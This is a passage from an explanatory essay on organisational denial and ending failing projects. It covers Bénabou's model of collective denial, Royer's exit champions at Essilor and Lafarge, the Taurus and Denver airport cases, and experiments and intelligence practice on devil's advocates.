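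Now suppose her four colleagues are in denial and carry on. Their choice means she loses 8 whatever she does. If she faces the news, she also suffers dread worth 2, for a total of −10. If she denies it, she loses 1 by working and 10 at the end, including that 8. Her hope is a little weaker this time, because someone who regularly explains away bad news can't fully trust her own good mood. She falls back on the original 80% chance that all is well, which gives an expected payoff of 6 and hope worth 1.5. Her total is −9.5, so denial is now the better choice.

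| | Colleagues stop: Claire faces the news | Colleagues stop: Claire denies it | Colleagues carry on: Claire faces the news | Colleagues carry on: Claire denies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of working | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hope or dread | 0 | +2.5 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Final payoff | 0 | −2 | −8 | −10 |
| Total | 0 | −0.5 | −10 | −9.5 |

Claire loses 3 by being in denial, 1 from the work and 2 from the extra damage, whether or not her colleagues are in denial too. Denial improves her feelings by only 2.5 if they are realistic, but by 3.5 if they are in denial, because it then also spares her the dread of what they are doing. She has the same information in both cases, and nobody has tried to persuade her.

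The other four managers face the same choice. If they all expect realism, they all stop and lose nothing. If they all expect denial, they all carry on, and each ends up with −9.5. Either pattern can keep itself going. Bénabou shows that this is possible when:

(1 − q) × (θ if good − θ if bad) < (1 − α) × (− θ if bad)

Here q is the original chance of good news. The left side is the hope that habitual deniers lose because they can't quite trust their own optimism. The right side is the harm each person suffers when colleagues persist, which denial lets that person overlook. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8, so the condition holds.

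The strength of feeling also has to be between about 0.21 and 0.30 in this example. Everyone faces the news if the feeling is weaker, and everyone denies it if the feeling is stronger. Claire's 0.25 is within the range, but the range is narrow, so the example shows what can happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

Denial becomes more likely as people have a larger stake in the group and fewer ways out, for instance because their skills or reputations are worth little elsewhere. A more attractive prize also makes denial more likely. Worse news can make people face reality, because mistakes now do them more harm, but it can also push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied.

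In a second version of Bénabou's model, people prefer to learn their fate later rather than sooner, and they want to know even less as their colleagues' ignorance puts them at greater risk. This resembles Lafarge's failure to update its market study as the product changed. Essilor's shortened tests look similar, although Royer blames the timetable for those.

#### Leaders and bearers of bad news

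In Bénabou's model, when some people affect others more than they are affected in return, those lower in a hierarchy tend to adopt their superiors' attitudes to bad news. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager invests too optimistically, but the manager loses little if they work harder than the project deserves. The workers therefore have a strong reason to share the manager's denial, while the manager has hardly any reason to share theirs. If the manager faces facts, the workers can bear to face them too. The workers' realism affects the manager only when both sides are partly in denial.

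The model also explains why groups turn on people who bring bad news. Suppose the five managers are in denial and have already done the work when somebody proves that the project is bad. They can't recover the effort or avoid the loss of 10. The proof only replaces each manager's hope, worth 1.5, with dread, worth −2.5, so they are better off not listening. Because they can all foresee this, each can rely on denial from the start with little fear that somebody will spoil it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

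If the messenger arrives before the five managers have done the work, they would all gain by changing course, but only if they did it together. A manager who accepts the news while the others carry on gets −10, the worst total in the table. The managers may also suspect the messenger of having an agenda. If they cared far more about hope, they would all prefer not to know, even while there was still time to stop.

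Yet before any news arrives, the same managers would choose to belong to a group that faces facts, because habitual denial leaves each of them worse off by 2.7 on average in the example. Most of this loss comes from the one time in five when the news is bad. The rest comes from good news, which habitual deniers can't fully enjoy because they would have felt much the same after bad news. Bénabou concludes that organisations should protect dissent in advance, for example by safeguarding whistle-blowers and appointing devil's advocates. If a company waits until bad news arrives, the people setting the rules will prefer not to hear it.

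### How well the model fits the French projects

Royer and Bénabou agree that people in a doomed project can sincerely believe in it and that their colleagues help sustain that belief. They would also give a company similar advice about timing, since Royer wants it to set clear criteria before enthusiasm takes over. In Bénabou's full model, denial can take effort or cause stress, for example when people get rid of evidence or try not to think about it. Vague criteria presumably make denial easier, because a test with no pass mark gives people no clear failure to ignore.

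Royer and Bénabou disagree about how belief spreads. In Royer's account, believers persuade and copy each other. The two Lafarge employees who took a champion's word for the product missed the bad news because they didn't know enough to recognise it, not because they were hiding from it. In Bénabou's model, everyone sees the same news and understands it, and there is no charismatic champion. Claire also can't notice in his model that her colleagues have stopped work, which she could hardly miss on a ten-year project.

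The direction of influence also differs. At Lafarge, the belief moved up the company when an engineering manager and an operations director won over top management. Bénabou's model could help explain how the belief persisted at lower levels once the leaders shared it, but not how they came to share it.

A more serious difficulty is that the stakes at Essilor fit Bénabou's model less well than those at Enron. In the model, denial spreads only if colleagues' persistence hurts the people around them. That was true at Enron, where employees stood to lose their jobs and their pensions together. Royer doesn't report that Essilor's lens threatened anybody's savings, and every extra year of production was welcome to those who hoped to keep the lens factories busy. Team members' reputations may have suffered more as the failure grew, though, and Bénabou counts reputation as a stake of this kind.

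Parts of this account have experimental support. Bénabou cites two studies in which people received accurate information about how they ranked on an intelligence test. They adjusted their opinion of themselves too little after bad news, and less than after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, so it seems to depend on caring about the answer.

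Bénabou also cites evidence from the American housing crash. Middle managers who worked on mortgage securities apparently believed in what they were selling, since they were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. The evidence is much better for individual wishful thinking than for his account of how it spreads.

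The model helps explain why newcomers ended both projects. A manager who takes over late hasn't spent years on the work and can more easily blame others for its failure, so the bad news is less painful to accept. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Lafarge's manager of mineral fillers was also a newcomer, and the team had no trouble ignoring the warning.

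## What does an exit champion do?

Lafarge's manager of mineral fillers and its new operations director both joined the project late and came to doubt it, but only the operations director managed to end it. Royer attributes the difference partly to the director's approach and partly to his standing in the company. She says much the same of Essilor's new head of research.

### From taking over a project to ending it

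Nobody had asked either exit champion to close the project, and at first neither was sure that it should close. The signs were bad, but little solid data supported them, and believers could still point to an occasional good result.

The exit champions first had to find out what their companies did not know, through the new head of research's own assessment at Essilor and a task force at Lafarge. The missing facts were fairly ordinary, such as how many lenses the market would buy or how long Lafarge's other products would take to reach a pilot test. The companies had either never collected these facts or let them go out of date, and Royer doesn't suggest that believers had hidden them.

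People can agree on a figure and still disagree about whether it is bad enough to justify stopping. Royer therefore wants exit champions to use clear criteria and, where the company has none, to agree on some with the believers. Lafarge seems never to have set a limit for the wider range of products, so team members who accepted the task force's estimate of time and cost could still reject the advice to stop.

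Both exit champions failed to persuade top management at first, but these defeats led to new evidence from the marketing study at Essilor and the disappointing coating trial at Lafarge. An exit champion who can't get a project stopped may still get it tested, and top management can't easily dismiss results it asked for.

A devil's advocate would have done only the first part of this work. If Essilor had assigned someone in 1979 to argue against the lens, that person would have asked whether the layers would hold, and the researchers would have promised to make sure they did. An exit champion would have insisted on the two-year durability test, and should have reported the result even if the lens had passed. Experiments on assigned dissent can show how well arguing works, but an exit champion relies mainly on evidence.

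### What the role requires

Royer sets several conditions for an exit champion to succeed. The two exit champions she describes met most of them, but the two early critics whom colleagues ignored also met some.

| Condition | The two exit champions | The two early critics |
|---|---|---|
| Direct involvement | Held a leading post on the project | Also worked on it, though only by chance |
| Credibility | Top management thought well of them | Colleagues saw one as a habitual sceptic and the other as ignorant of industry |
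| Long service | Had spent a long time at the company | Lafarge had only recently hired its critic |
| Allies | Contacts at several levels backed the decision to stop | No known allies |
| Persistence | Carried on after a first defeat | Stopped asking questions |
| A motive | Unknown | Unknown |
| No orders to kill the project | Made up their own minds | Nobody had sent them either |

Royer thinks direct involvement matters because believers can easily dismiss a critic from elsewhere in the company as badly informed or as a rival. It wasn't enough on its own, since the early critics were directly involved too. Credibility, allies and persistence better distinguish the exit champions from the early critics. These three probably depend on one another, because people find it easier to keep arguing when senior colleagues are listening.

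Timing may have mattered as much as any of these. Essilor's director raised his doubts in 1979, before the company had sold any of the lenses, and a better-liked manager might also have failed then. The head of research could point to seven years of poor sales. Four people are too few to show which of these conditions an exit champion needs.

There is even less evidence about motive. Both exit champions had other duties, so ending the project would not leave them without a job, but that doesn't explain why they took the trouble. Royer's only direct testimony comes from an exit champion at another company, who told her about needing to believe in the work and not wanting to waste time on something worthless.

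Royer doubted that top management could appoint exit champions, and she insisted that an exit champion is not a henchman sent from above to kill a project. CBS Executive Education's *The most expensive mistake is not the error, but continuing it* misreads her last condition when it credits her with recommending that companies appoint exit champions who have the authority to halt projects. Neither of her two exit champions had stop authority, which is the power to halt an action as distinct from the right to warn or advise. They could only recommend, and top management decided, so they needed credibility and allies, which a person with full stop authority could partly do without.

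### How the two kinds of champion compare

Like project champions, exit champions take up the role on their own initiative and need energy and determination to get past people who doubt them. At other companies Royer studied, exit champions had been project champions earlier in their careers.

A project champion works amid uncertainty and often breaks the company's procedures to get something new going. An exit champion has to reduce the uncertainty, usually by introducing procedures or reviving ones people have stopped following.

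Project champions and exit champions also risk their reputations at different times. A project champion may turn out to be wrong, but nobody knows until the project fails, which took about ten years at Essilor. An exit champion attacks a popular project, so their reputation suffers immediately, even if the attack is justified. There were no public rows at Essilor or Lafarge, but the project champions and their teams questioned the exit champions' intentions, and people described the exit champions as villains or destroyers of dreams. Exit champions may never get full credit, because once a company stops a project, nobody can find out for certain whether it would have worked.

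Royer suggests that companies could make the role more attractive by telling stories about exit champions who saved them millions, as they already do about people who launched successful products. Top management should also make clear that it welcomes opposition to a popular project and may even reward it. In return, it should hold exit champions to the same standard of evidence that it should have applied to the believers.

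### An exit champion's own account

Knockaert and Grima (2026), in *Arrêter un projet d'innovation Une analyse du rôle du champion de l'arrêt*, studied the role through auto-ethnography, a method in which researchers treat their own experience as data. They analyzed the experience of a human resources director, presumably Knockaert or Grima, who became an exit champion.

They found that an exit champion uses as wide a range of tactics as a project champion, relies on allies, and is under heavy emotional strain because the role conflicts with the champion's other personal and professional roles. The findings on tactics and allies agree with Royer's. The finding on emotional strain fills a gap in her account, which deals mostly with damage to reputation and exclusion from the team.

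A single self-study can show what the role feels like, but not how often it works or whether other exit champions suffer as much. The director also had an obvious reason to see the opposition as justified. The project was an organisational innovation, meaning a change in how an organisation works rather than a new product. Knockaert and Grima treat the exit champion as an opponent of innovation, whereas Royer's exit champions tried to find out whether the project could work before they opposed it. Someone could therefore fit Knockaert and Grima's description while blocking a good change.

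Such opposition can take many forms. In an earlier and much larger study, *L'opposant*, Knockaert, Grima and Kletz (2021) interviewed 46 opponents and 15 champions of 29 organisational innovations. Some opponents were hostile, insulting colleagues, refusing to lend staff or money, and trading favours to build coalitions. Others stalled or stayed away from meetings. A third group tried to improve the plan. During one reorganisation in banking and insurance, staff representatives worked with an outside expert and eventually agreed with management on a complete redesign.

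Hostile opposition rarely succeeded, which supports Royer's preference for evidence over confrontation. But the constructive opponents mostly changed projects rather than ending them. Opponents in general tried mainly to influence their peers and subordinates and seldom top management, whereas both of Royer's exit champions took their case to top management. Knockaert and colleagues suspected that some opponents were acting on orders, which would make them the henchmen that Royer wanted to distinguish from exit champions.

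### Taurus and the chief executive who waited

The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project is one of the closest matches to Royer's account from outside her own research. Taurus was a computer system for settling share trades, or transferring the shares and the money after a sale. The exchange started it in 1986 to replace a paper-based process. *Cutting Your Losses*, a 2000 article by Mark Keil and Ramiro Montealegre in MIT Sloan Management Review, bases its account of the project largely on a book by the management researcher Helga Drummond.

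Banks, brokers and other users wanted different things from Taurus. Late in 1989, after considering 17 designs, they agreed on a very complicated compromise that was expected to cost £50 million and start working in October 1991. Peter Rawlins became the exchange's chief executive in November 1989. He told Drummond that he had doubted Taurus from the beginning and had raised his concerns, but everyone told him to leave it alone because it was the one thing going well. He had drastic reforms to carry out elsewhere, so he left it alone for three years.

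The exchange chose a ready-made software package that its staff expected to adapt in about a year for £1 million. By the middle of 1992, it had spent £14 million and done only half the work. In August 1991 it had asked the consultants Coopers & Lybrand for a review, and they concluded that the project was still feasible but would finish at least a year late. But a Coopers partner was already overseeing Taurus full time, so the firm was partly judging its own work.

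Rawlins finally acted in the autumn of 1992, when he refused a request for 18 more consultants and hired another firm, Andersen Consulting, to examine the project. In December Andersen reported that the system was "not designed, let alone built" and would need another three years. Rawlins decided to cancel it.

Before going to the board, Rawlins hired a senior Coopers partner to investigate as well, because he expected the board's members to say that he had lost his nerve and that Coopers knew better. In February 1993 Coopers reported that Taurus needed at least 15 more months of work and then a year of testing. Rawlins's staff also worked out what would happen if the project stopped, and found that the exchange could keep using its existing system, Talisman, while it built something simpler.

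Rawlins then spent weeks privately preparing the chairman, trusted board members, leaders of the securities industry and the Bank of England. He recalled that they were "terrified" and looked for any reason to carry on. He promised to take the blame. On 11 March 1993 he put the case to the board, which cancelled Taurus, and he resigned the same day. The exchange had spent more than £80 million, and City firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for the system.

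Rawlins found missing data, built alliances and persisted, much as Royer would advise. But he had not been at the exchange long when he took charge, so long service may matter less for someone of high rank. Despite his rank, he still had to persuade the board to agree.

His case also suggests that someone can have an exit champion's doubts and position for years without acting as one. Much of the evidence is his own recollection, which makes him look perceptive, though slow to act. MIT Sloan Management Review also treats his account of the resignation cautiously, because he said he had been planning to leave at the end of 1993 anyway.

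### Denver airport and the four phases

Researchers call reducing commitment to an earlier course of action de-escalation, whether that means abandoning a project or changing it substantially. In *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects*, Montealegre and Keil (2000) studied the automated baggage system at Denver International Airport and divided the process into four phases. People recognise the problem, re-examine what they have been doing, search for an alternative and carry out an exit strategy.

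In April 1992, Denver signed a $175.6 million contract for a system of 3,100 computer-controlled carts to carry bags all over the airport. The airport was due to open in October 1993, but construction problems and then the baggage system delayed it. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. The reporters saw piles of clothes and other belongings under the tracks.

Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely. At first he said the airport would not open until he had seen the automated baggage system work. But each day of delay cost about $1 million and the city had bonds to repay, so the city re-examined the problem. It needed an open airport more than it needed an automated baggage system, and people could move bags with ordinary tugs and carts. An outside consultant helped make this seem a respectable choice.

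Carrying it out was harder because United Airlines had put a lot of work into automation and tried to block the change. The city had to negotiate, and United kept a scaled-down system for its own concourse while the other two concourses used carts. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and almost $2 billion over budget. Officials called the carts a temporary fix and a "future backup system", which spared them from admitting that the original decision had been a mistake.

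Denver doesn't fit Royer's account very well. Webb had publicly committed himself to the system, and he changed his mind under pressure from costs and a very public failure. No internal sceptic seems to have spent months collecting evidence and winning him over. The consultant supplied some of the evidence, but the city had hired the consultant to help.

Denver and Taurus point to a task Royer hardly mentions, finding something to do instead. Rawlins could offer Talisman and a simpler successor, and Webb could offer carts. Essilor had its new plastic lens on the way. Royer mentions no replacement at Lafarge, but the company could return to its main business. An exit champion who has shown that a project will fail may still lose if nobody knows what the organisation would do without it.

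The work can also fall to several people. *Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen* (Mähring, Keil and colleagues, 2008) identifies seven roles in a troubled attempt to build one administrative system for all Danish universities: messenger, exit sponsor, exit champion, exit blocker, exit catalyst, legitimizer and scapegoat. It concludes that ending or redirecting a project depends on both whether people fill these roles and how the roles interact. At the stock exchange, for example, Rawlins was both exit champion and scapegoat, while the consultants legitimized his decision.

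Mähring and colleagues also cite research by Pan and others on a case in which the project champion was crucial to the turnaround. A champion who stays committed to the goal but gives up a failing plan may be more persuasive than an opponent, since the champion is hard to accuse of wanting the project to fail.

### Auditors, consultants and outside pressure

For *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, Keil and Robey (1999) interviewed 42 information systems auditors, whose job includes checking on software projects, about one troubled project each. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors, outside consultants or similar people triggered the change of course. No single factor always turned a project around.

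Keil and Robey tested twelve factors that earlier research had linked to de-escalation and, according to Mähring and colleagues, found support for seven. These included clearer criteria for success and failure, more regular evaluation, publicly stated limits, and having different people approve and evaluate a project. These match Royer's advice on procedures, and most don't require an exit champion. But the auditors were volunteers who each chose which project to describe, so their answers can't show how often any of these measures works.

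The same interviews include someone who succeeded in an assigned role. In *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998), an audit manager describes warning the audit director that a new system could crash the company's core business processes. The two of them took the case to the board, which cancelled the project. The manager had thought about quitting. He or she credited much of the success to having the trust of colleagues and senior executives. The auditors had also presented themselves as members of the team rather than police.

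This audit manager had credibility and allies, but was checking the project as part of the job, whereas Royer's exit champions ran the projects they chose to question. So an official reviewer may be able to do an exit champion's work, which matters for safety teams at AI companies. Another auditor told Keil they had never seen a project stopped just because internal audit issued a report, but thought senior managers might listen if other parts of the company agreed. Several auditors kept quiet about failing projects because they feared for their careers. One of them had blown the whistle before and ended up unemployed.

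Projects can also end without anyone inside winning the argument. CBS Executive Education describes a Scandinavian hospital IT system that cost 3.5 billion Danish kroner and lasted eight years despite repeated warnings from staff. The project's leaders acted only after a system-wide failure disrupted the hospitals. The staff had the evidence but lacked influence over the people who could stop the project.

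Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2023), in *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard*, examined 30 very large infrastructure projects that ended during construction, 18 of them nuclear power plants. They traced the endings to six kinds of cause: social and political opposition, environmental problems, financial distress, regulation, technology and events beyond anyone's control. None of the six was a determined internal opponent. This is only weak evidence against Royer's claim that failing projects rarely stop without an exit champion, because the sample was not limited to failing projects. The study also relied on public sources such as newspapers and official statements, which would often miss a manager who had argued privately for stopping.

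## Do appointed sceptics work?

Royer's exit champions appointed themselves, so a company that wants one has to hope that the right person turns up. Appointing someone would be more reliable, provided an appointed critic could do the job equally well. From 1587, the Catholic Church appointed an official, the original devil's advocate, to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Psychologists and management researchers have tested such critics for about fifty years, and intelligence agencies have employed them for almost as long.

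### Assigned critics compared with no critics

In 1986 the management researchers Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to decide on a business strategy. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. In devil's advocacy groups, some members criticised the plan that the others had drawn up. In dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also had to propose a rival plan. Both methods that used critics led to better recommendations than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups liked working together more and accepted their group's decision more readily.

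Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups with their own members to find out why structured conflict did better than consensus. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made significantly better recommendations than their average member. Consensus groups didn't, so they gained little from meeting. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested the methods with fast-advancing middle managers, and structured conflict again did better than consensus.

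Charles Schwenk pooled the results of such studies in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from five decades. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, favoured dialectical inquiry. Managers may find criticism easier to act on when it comes with an alternative, as it did at Denver airport and the London Stock Exchange.

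Fjermestad also noticed that the experiments leave out leadership. A group of students has no chief executive who helped choose its members, and nobody in it has spent ten years on the plan. The group also usually has to make a new plan rather than give up an old one. The experiments are therefore good evidence that assigned criticism improves a new decision, but much weaker evidence that it can overturn a shared belief.

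### Does it matter whether the critic means it?

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that a company could get the benefits of dissent from someone who was only playing a role. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments that kept the critic's arguments the same and changed only the reason for making them.

In the experiment she began in 1998, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, rising in steps of $75,000 from almost nothing to more than $525,000. Everyone privately favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, though the researchers had written them in advance.

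In some groups all the messages agreed. In others, one person argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a real dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Participants who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position than those who faced a real dissenter.

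Nemeth takes this to mean that devil's advocates help people convince themselves they were right all along. But the comparison is between devil's advocates and authentic dissenters, so it doesn't show that an assigned critic is worse than no critic.

In the later experiment, published by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers in 2001, groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested as many solutions as they could. Some faced a real dissenter. The rest faced a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to oppose the assigned argument, or known to match it. The dissenters and devil's advocates all used the same script. Participants found more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissent was real. What they knew about the devil's advocate's own view made no significant difference.

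A volunteer's objection deserves more weight than a devil's advocate's because the volunteer speaks up only when worried. Suppose a company has 50 projects and five of them are hopeless. A devil's advocate who has to oppose all 50 will be right about 10% of them, which anyone could have guessed beforehand. A critic who speaks up only when worried might object to four of the hopeless projects and nine of the 45 sound ones, and so be right four times in 13, or about 31% of the time. The volunteer's objection is therefore informative before anyone has heard the argument, whereas people can learn from the devil's advocate only by examining the reasons given.

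The same arithmetic helps explain why Essilor's managers ignored a director who, they said, was always sceptical. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-question questionnaire, developed in four studies with 1,481 people, that measures how inclined a person is to dissent. A company could use the questionnaire to find willing critics, but for the same reason, the most willing might also be the easiest to discount.

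This can't fully explain Nemeth's results. In one version, everybody knew that the devil's advocate believed the argument, so her opinion was as informative as a real dissenter's, but the benefit of dissent still disappeared. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind. If she is right, a company may make a sincere critic less effective by giving them an official title.

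Her experiments were very different from a boardroom discussion. Strangers typed to one another for a short time, and the researchers counted thoughts and ideas, not good decisions. A devil's advocate who followed a script couldn't look for an awkward fact and bring it to the next meeting, as a good one in a company would.

### Putting people who disagree in the same group

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested how groups search for information, which is closer to an exit champion's work. They put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

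Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement countered this tendency better than devil's advocacy. Confidence was part of the reason, since people who are sure of an answer see less need to check it. The result fits Lafarge, where the team was sure of its filler and let its market study go out of date.

The researchers found out what people thought and formed the groups accordingly, rather than asking the dissenters to dissent. A company could do the same instead of relying on luck for authentic dissent. It would have to do so early, because after several years of shared belief there may be few dissenters left to choose from.

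The experiment most relevant to failing projects came seven years later. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. They again compared groups that agreed at the start with groups that didn't, and assigned a devil's advocate to some groups of each kind. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

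So an appointed sceptic may be more useful for supporting real dissent than for replacing it. Perhaps the procedure gives the minority time to speak and stops the majority from treating disagreement as rudeness. One laboratory result is weak evidence for company policy, but this experiment at least measured whether people kept backing a losing choice.

Companies also often try to stop escalation by handing the decision to someone new. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) found that newcomers can carry on another person's losing investment when they feel a connection with that person. This may be why the new managers at Essilor and Lafarge were exceptional. Simply encouraging arguments can also go wrong. Across the studies that De Dreu and Weingart pooled, disagreement about the task had an average correlation of about −0.23 with team performance. Some of those teams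 may have argued because they were already failing, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that all conflict is healthy.

Recent experiments have tested a critic with no career to lose. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the devil's advocate in twelve groups, each with three senior members and one junior. Participants were more satisfied with both the discussion and the outcome when the model gave counterarguments, and the juniors gained most. Participants could blame the model for an unpopular point. But greater satisfaction doesn't mean the groups reached better decisions, since the consensus groups of 1986 were the most satisfied and made the worst recommendations.

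An assigned critic can also do serious research. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that requires a written case against each share it has decided to buy. The critic has to find evidence, spends several days on the memo, and then defends it under questioning. Nemeth calls the practice something like a clone of authentic dissent. Her description comes from an interview and doesn't establish that the memos improved the firm's returns.

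### George Ball and the domesticated dissenter

The best-known devil's advocate in American government was a sincere opponent of the policy he argued against. George Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, spent much of 1964 and 1965 trying to stop President Lyndon Johnson from sending more troops to Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum that challenged the case for escalation. In July 1965 he warned Johnson that once the United States suffered heavy casualties, it would find it almost impossible to stop without humiliation. Later that month Johnson announced that he would raise the number of troops from 75,000 to 125,000.

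James Thomson, an Asia specialist who had worked in the State Department and the White House, explained Ball's failure in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an April 1968 article in the Atlantic. Once Ball began to express doubts, Thomson wrote, his colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him as the in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to speak from time to time, but they listened to his arguments instead of answering them. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues that they had given the opposing case a fair hearing. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters.

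Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet about one decision to have more influence over the next, then had the same reason to keep quiet again. Resigning would end their influence, so the most loyal doubters could wait indefinitely to speak up.

Ball disliked being called a devil's advocate. In his memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), he recalled that Johnson used the label so that outsiders who heard of Ball's opposition would not think the administration was divided. Ball was annoyed that academics later mistook his campaign for a formal exercise. His case resembles the version of Nemeth's experiment in which everyone knew that the devil's advocate was sincere, except that Ball had chosen his position before anyone gave him the role.

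Some of Johnson's advisers already had doubts, so Ball's case is an imperfect test of whether dissent can overcome collective belief. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, described avoiding a humiliating defeat as 70% of the American aim. Someone who thinks that way may accept a critic's forecast and still refuse to stop. Ball needed to persuade such people that the consequences of leaving were bearable, which was harder than persuading them that victory was unlikely.

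### Israel's review unit

Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in October 1973 surprised both Israeli and American intelligence, and both governments then considered assigning people to question their analysts' conclusions. William Colby, the American director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how his staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, then spent most of the year working on a proposal and interviewed the managers it would affect.

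The managers had reasonable objections. They thought a role-player would drift towards extreme positions because everyone knew it was an act. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies had no grounds to believe. But Colby's staff noticed that managers were readiest to accept the versions least likely to have a real effect. The initiative ended without a permanent unit.

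Israel set up a unit of appointed sceptics inside Aman, its military intelligence directorate. The unit is informally called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". In *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), published by the Israeli security think tank INSS, Kobi Michael reviews a history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza. The three found that the unit did its job better when the head of Aman trusted the head of the unit. The unit's standing depended on the organisation whose views it was supposed to challenge.

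Sternberg and his colleagues also describe practical difficulties. Constant criticism strained relations with the research division, and the small group of reviewers couldn't know every subject as well as the analysts did. Analysts also often wrote assessments that were too vague to challenge, a problem similar to the one with Lafarge's conditions for its factory in Royer's account.

The unit was sometimes right and still failed to change anything. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile fired by the armed group Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship. The crew had not switched on its anti-missile system, because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, the devil's advocate had pointed to reports that it did. The unit had specific evidence in this case, though any unit that disputes many assessments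 will sometimes be right by chance.

#### The warnings of September 2023

By 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). A paper for the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reports that it had lost rank as well as staff. The unit declined despite official praise. The head of Aman had recently given an award to a history of the unit and written the history's introduction.

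Before Hamas attacked on 7 October, Israel's leaders believed that the group, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet and could not mount a large invasion. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged this belief four times in seven days in September. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case in a speech on 26 September and the next day at a discussion before the head of military intelligence.

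He described these efforts in a letter written in December, when he had a strong motive to stress his foresight, but many people had received the notes and could have contradicted him. His argument was mainly strategic. He thought Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. Even a commander who agreed would not have known when or where to expect an attack, or how large it would be.

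Other people had the missing details. A sergeant in signals intelligence reported that Hamas was rehearsing an invasion plan that Israel had captured, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. Soldiers watching the border reported suspicious activity increasingly often, and one commander threatened a soldier with a court martial if she kept talking about it. These authentic dissenters had fresh evidence but neither rank nor access, while the review unit had access but only a general argument. Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts could have used a war game to test whether Hamas could carry out the captured plan, which would have combined the dissenters' evidence with the review unit's access and argument.

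They doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded leaders who were so reluctant to believe it. No senior leader is known to have requested a sceptical review of the intelligence on Gaza until the early hours of 7 October, when the army's chief of staff ordered one. In Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*, dozens of reservists complain that little has changed since then and accuse military intelligence of still silencing dissent.

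### Paying people to stop

Some companies try to make a project's own team more willing to stop it, so that they rely less on a separate sceptic. The most famous example is X, the laboratory where Google's parent company Alphabet develops speculative inventions. Its head, Astro Teller, said in a 2016 TED talk that X had paid a bonus to every member of teams that ended their own projects. The teams ranged from two people to more than thirty. X also encourages teams to set "kill criteria", which are results a project must achieve to continue.

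X's favourite example is Foghorn, a project to make fuel from seawater. The team aimed to produce the fuel for the equivalent of about $5 a gallon within five years. When the team concluded that it could not, it recommended stopping, and X ended the project in 2016. A price target is much harder to reinterpret than Lafarge's condition that customers should accept the product.

All of this comes from X, which benefits from a reputation for ending projects sensibly. Teller's account doesn't show whether the teams would have stopped without the bonuses. Alphabet's record with larger projects is more mixed. Loon, which used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access, started at X in 2011 and became a separate Alphabet company in 2018. Alphabet closed it in January 2021 because it couldn't get the costs low enough. Ten years may have been a reasonable time to test such a difficult technology,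 but Essilor spent about as long on its lens.

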